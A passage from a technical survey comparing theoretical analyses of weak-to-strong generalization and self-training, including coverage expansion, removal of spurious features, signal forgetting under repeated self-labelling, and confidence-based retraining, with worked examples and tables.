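Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The weak supervisor is a simple rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The student is a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. They found a review's neighbours by paraphrasing it with language models. The student's errors below are the worst of five runs.

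| Correct answer | Measured c | Supervisor's error | Limit from the theorem | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The theorem guarantees an improvement for negative reviews but not for positive ones, and the student improved only on the negative ones. This is a better test than most weak-to-strong theories have had, but it covers only one task and a very crude supervisor. The search for the worst-expanding set was heuristic, so the true values of c may be lower. The limits in the table match the formula with R = 0, and would rise to about 0.06 and 0.41 if the student were inconsistent on 5% of examples.

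The student's features matter as much as the data. A student that only counts words could fit every weak label, and so reproduce all of the supervisor's errors, by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible" in each review.

Lang and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's error for examples with no weak label. They use the term "coverage expansion" for success on these examples. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's error was 0.16 for negative reviews and 0.29 for positive ones, within the theorem's limits of 0.37 and 0.33. This result matters for supervisors that sometimes abstain, but in the 2023 language experiments the supervisor labelled every training question.

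### Self-training that removes a misleading feature

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies self-labels that change continually, as they do in the confidence loss. The model is linear, and its score is the sum of two parts. One part uses a signal that determines the correct answer. The other uses a spurious feature, which is correlated with the correct answer in the data used to train the first classifier but unrelated to it in the new data.

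The first classifier then trains on the new data without labels, minimizing the average of exp(−|score|). This loss behaves much like entropy and is small when the score is far from zero. Chen and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to relabelling the data with the classifier's own hard answers after every update.

A calculation shows why this can remove the spurious feature. Suppose the signal contributes 2 to the score and the spurious feature adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The average loss is then (e⁻¹ + e⁻³)/2, or 0.21. Without the spurious feature it is e⁻², or 0.14, so training reduces the feature's weight. But if the signal contributes nothing, the loss is 0.37 with the feature and 1 without it, so training increases the weight.

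Chen and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious feature shrinks towards zero under three main conditions. The signal must form well-separated, smooth clusters. The first classifier must already be fairly accurate on the new data, and it must not rely too heavily on the spurious feature.

Self-training can increase the weight on a spurious feature even when average confidence is high. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the model is already correct and extremely confident on most examples, so these have almost no effect on training. The few uncertain examples then make the weight grow. The smoothness condition excludes such cases by requiring examples at intermediate levels of confidence.

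This theorem suggests that self-labels can correct answers that the spurious feature had reversed, because they change weights that all the examples share. In the earlier calculation on an isolated question, they could only preserve an answer. Suppose a student learns during the warm-up to rely on the length of a question because its supervisor does. If most questions also contain a clear signal of the correct answer, self-labels might reduce this reliance.

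However, the theorem doesn't prove this for the confidence loss. Chen and colleagues use no outside labels once self-training starts, whereas Burns and colleagues give the weak labels a weight of at least 0.25 throughout. If the supervisor's errors depend on length, training on those labels continues to reward the student for using length. The proof also covers only linear models, though Chen and colleagues report that their findings carry over to multilayer networks in simulations with altered images of digits and faces.

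### When repeated self-labelling becomes harmful

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, study what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own predictions. They use linear regression with more features than examples. Only the first model trains on the original, noisy labels. In each later round, the previous model labels a fresh set of inputs, and a new model fits those labels exactly with the smallest possible weights.

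Because there are fewer examples than features, the new model in each round recovers only part of the previous model's weights. This removes random errors, which Wu and colleagues call denoising, but it also removes some of what the previous model had correctly learned, which they call signal forgetting.

In their simplest case, the signal lies along one direction in which the inputs vary s times as much as in any other. Let τ be the ratio of features to examples, minus 1. If the signal has variance 1, the error from forgetting after t rounds of self-training is

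(1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))²

Each round divides the noise part of the error by 1 + τ, but each fit also adds a small new error. The table applies the formulas to a case with s = 25, twice as many features as examples, and label noise as large as the signal.

| Rounds of self-training | Error from forgetting | Error from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.127 | 0.148 |
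| 6 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.315 | 0.001 | 0.316 |

Self-training helps for the first six rounds because it removes noise faster than signal. After that, little noise is left, and further rounds increase the error. With enough rounds, the model loses all of the signal and predicts zero, which has an error of 1.

The benefit of self-training depends on the signal lying in a direction where the inputs vary a lot. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the error moves steadily towards 1, the error of always predicting zero. Self-training then helps only if the first model's error was above 1.

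Wu and colleagues suggest that denoising resembles the mechanism behind weak-to-strong gains. The comparison is less convincing when the supervisor makes systematic errors, because any errors that lie along the same strong direction as the signal survive denoising as well as the signal does.

Forgetting of this kind is also unlikely to limit the confidence loss, because the weak labels remain part of the target throughout and hardening pushes predictions away from the middle, whereas repeated regression shrinks them towards zero. Without hardening, self-labels in this model have no effect beyond the shrinkage, and when there are at least as many examples as features, each round reproduces the previous model exactly.

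### Retraining on confident examples

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* uses the student's confidence differently, to select training examples. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, the student trains again on the examples it is most confident about. The labels in this second round still come from the supervisor, so the student's own answers never become targets.

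The second round uses generalized cross-entropy, a loss that limits the penalty for contradicting a label. Burns and colleagues saw no improvement from this loss in early trials that did not select examples. Here, retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons on image datasets, with mean relative gains between 4.3% and 11.7% depending on the dataset. Results fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points when retraining used all the examples instead of the confident ones, and by about 0.5 to 3.5 points when it used ordinary cross-entropy.

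The paper's theorems cover only the first two fits, not this retraining. In those fits, the supervisor learns from correct but noisy labels and the student learns from the supervisor's labels, both by linear regression on pretrained features. In this model, the student always outperforms its supervisor if it has enough weak labels and a minority group makes up the same share of both training sets. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares. For example, if the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data but 10% of the student's, the student can do worse than its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels.

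The theory still helps explain some of the retraining results. When the supervisor's data has few minority examples and the student's has many, selecting confident examples removes much of the minority group and brings its share closer to that in the supervisor's data. This could improve accuracy even if the student's confidence didn't indicate which weak labels are wrong. The confidence loss changes the targets instead of the mix of examples, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

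### How the analyses differ from the confidence loss

None of these analyses has a target that mixes weak labels with the student's own hardened answers.

| Work | What the student trains on | When the targets change | Class balance | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Weak probabilities mixed with its own hard answers | Every batch | Half of each batch hardens to "yes" | Pretrained model |
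| Wei and colleagues | Hard labels from an earlier model, plus consistency | Never | Minimum class size, only when there are no labels | Not modelled |
| Lang and colleagues | Hard weak labels | Never | No constraint | Not modelled |
| Chen and colleagues | Its own hard answers | Every update | Equal classes assumed | Fairly accurate classifier |
| Wu and colleagues | Its own unrounded predictions | Every round | Does not apply to regression | Model fitted to noisy labels |
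| *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, retraining | Hard weak labels on confident examples | Never | No constraint | Student after weak-to-strong training |

The analysis by Chen and colleagues is the closest match to the confidence loss in how often the self-labels change and in the importance of what the student knows at the start. It also follows the path that training takes, whereas Wei and colleagues describe the student with the lowest loss. The path matters because the confidence loss can have several minima, and the warm-up affects which one the student reaches.

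### Can self-training tell a true belief from a false one?

A long-standing objection to self-training is that it strengthens the model's existing predictions, right or wrong. With α = 1, the confidence loss contains no information about which answers are correct. If we reverse all the probabilities of a student that answers every question correctly, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, the loss stays the same. The batch cut-off doesn't distinguish the two students, because the reversed student also answers "yes" to half of a balanced batch.

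The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that something else already favours the correct answer. Chen and colleagues assume that the first classifier is fairly accurate. Wei and colleagues and Lang and colleagues rely on the labels, together with the expansion that lets correct labels outweigh errors nearby. Lang and colleagues require the supervisor to be right on more than half of each class, and Wei and colleagues require more than two thirds.

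The confidence loss can draw on both the weak labels and the student's pretraining, but neither is sure to be good enough. On BoolQ, GPT-2's labels were about 65% accurate, so their error rate must have exceeded one third in at least one class. That violates the condition set by Wei and colleagues, and the student trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than its supervisor. The theory guarantees nothing in such a case, but one failure can't show that its condition is the right one, especially since the theorem is about a different objective.

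Expansion is also least likely to hold for the errors that matter most. Suppose a supervisor gets the longest questions wrong. Rewording a long question usually produces another long question, so most of its neighbours also have wrong labels, with too few correct labels nearby to outweigh them. This fits the evidence from the 2023 experiments that the loss helps less when errors are easy to copy. A pretrained student might still do well if its features place long questions close to short ones with the same answer. The theorems assume this, but whether it holds depends on the model and the task.
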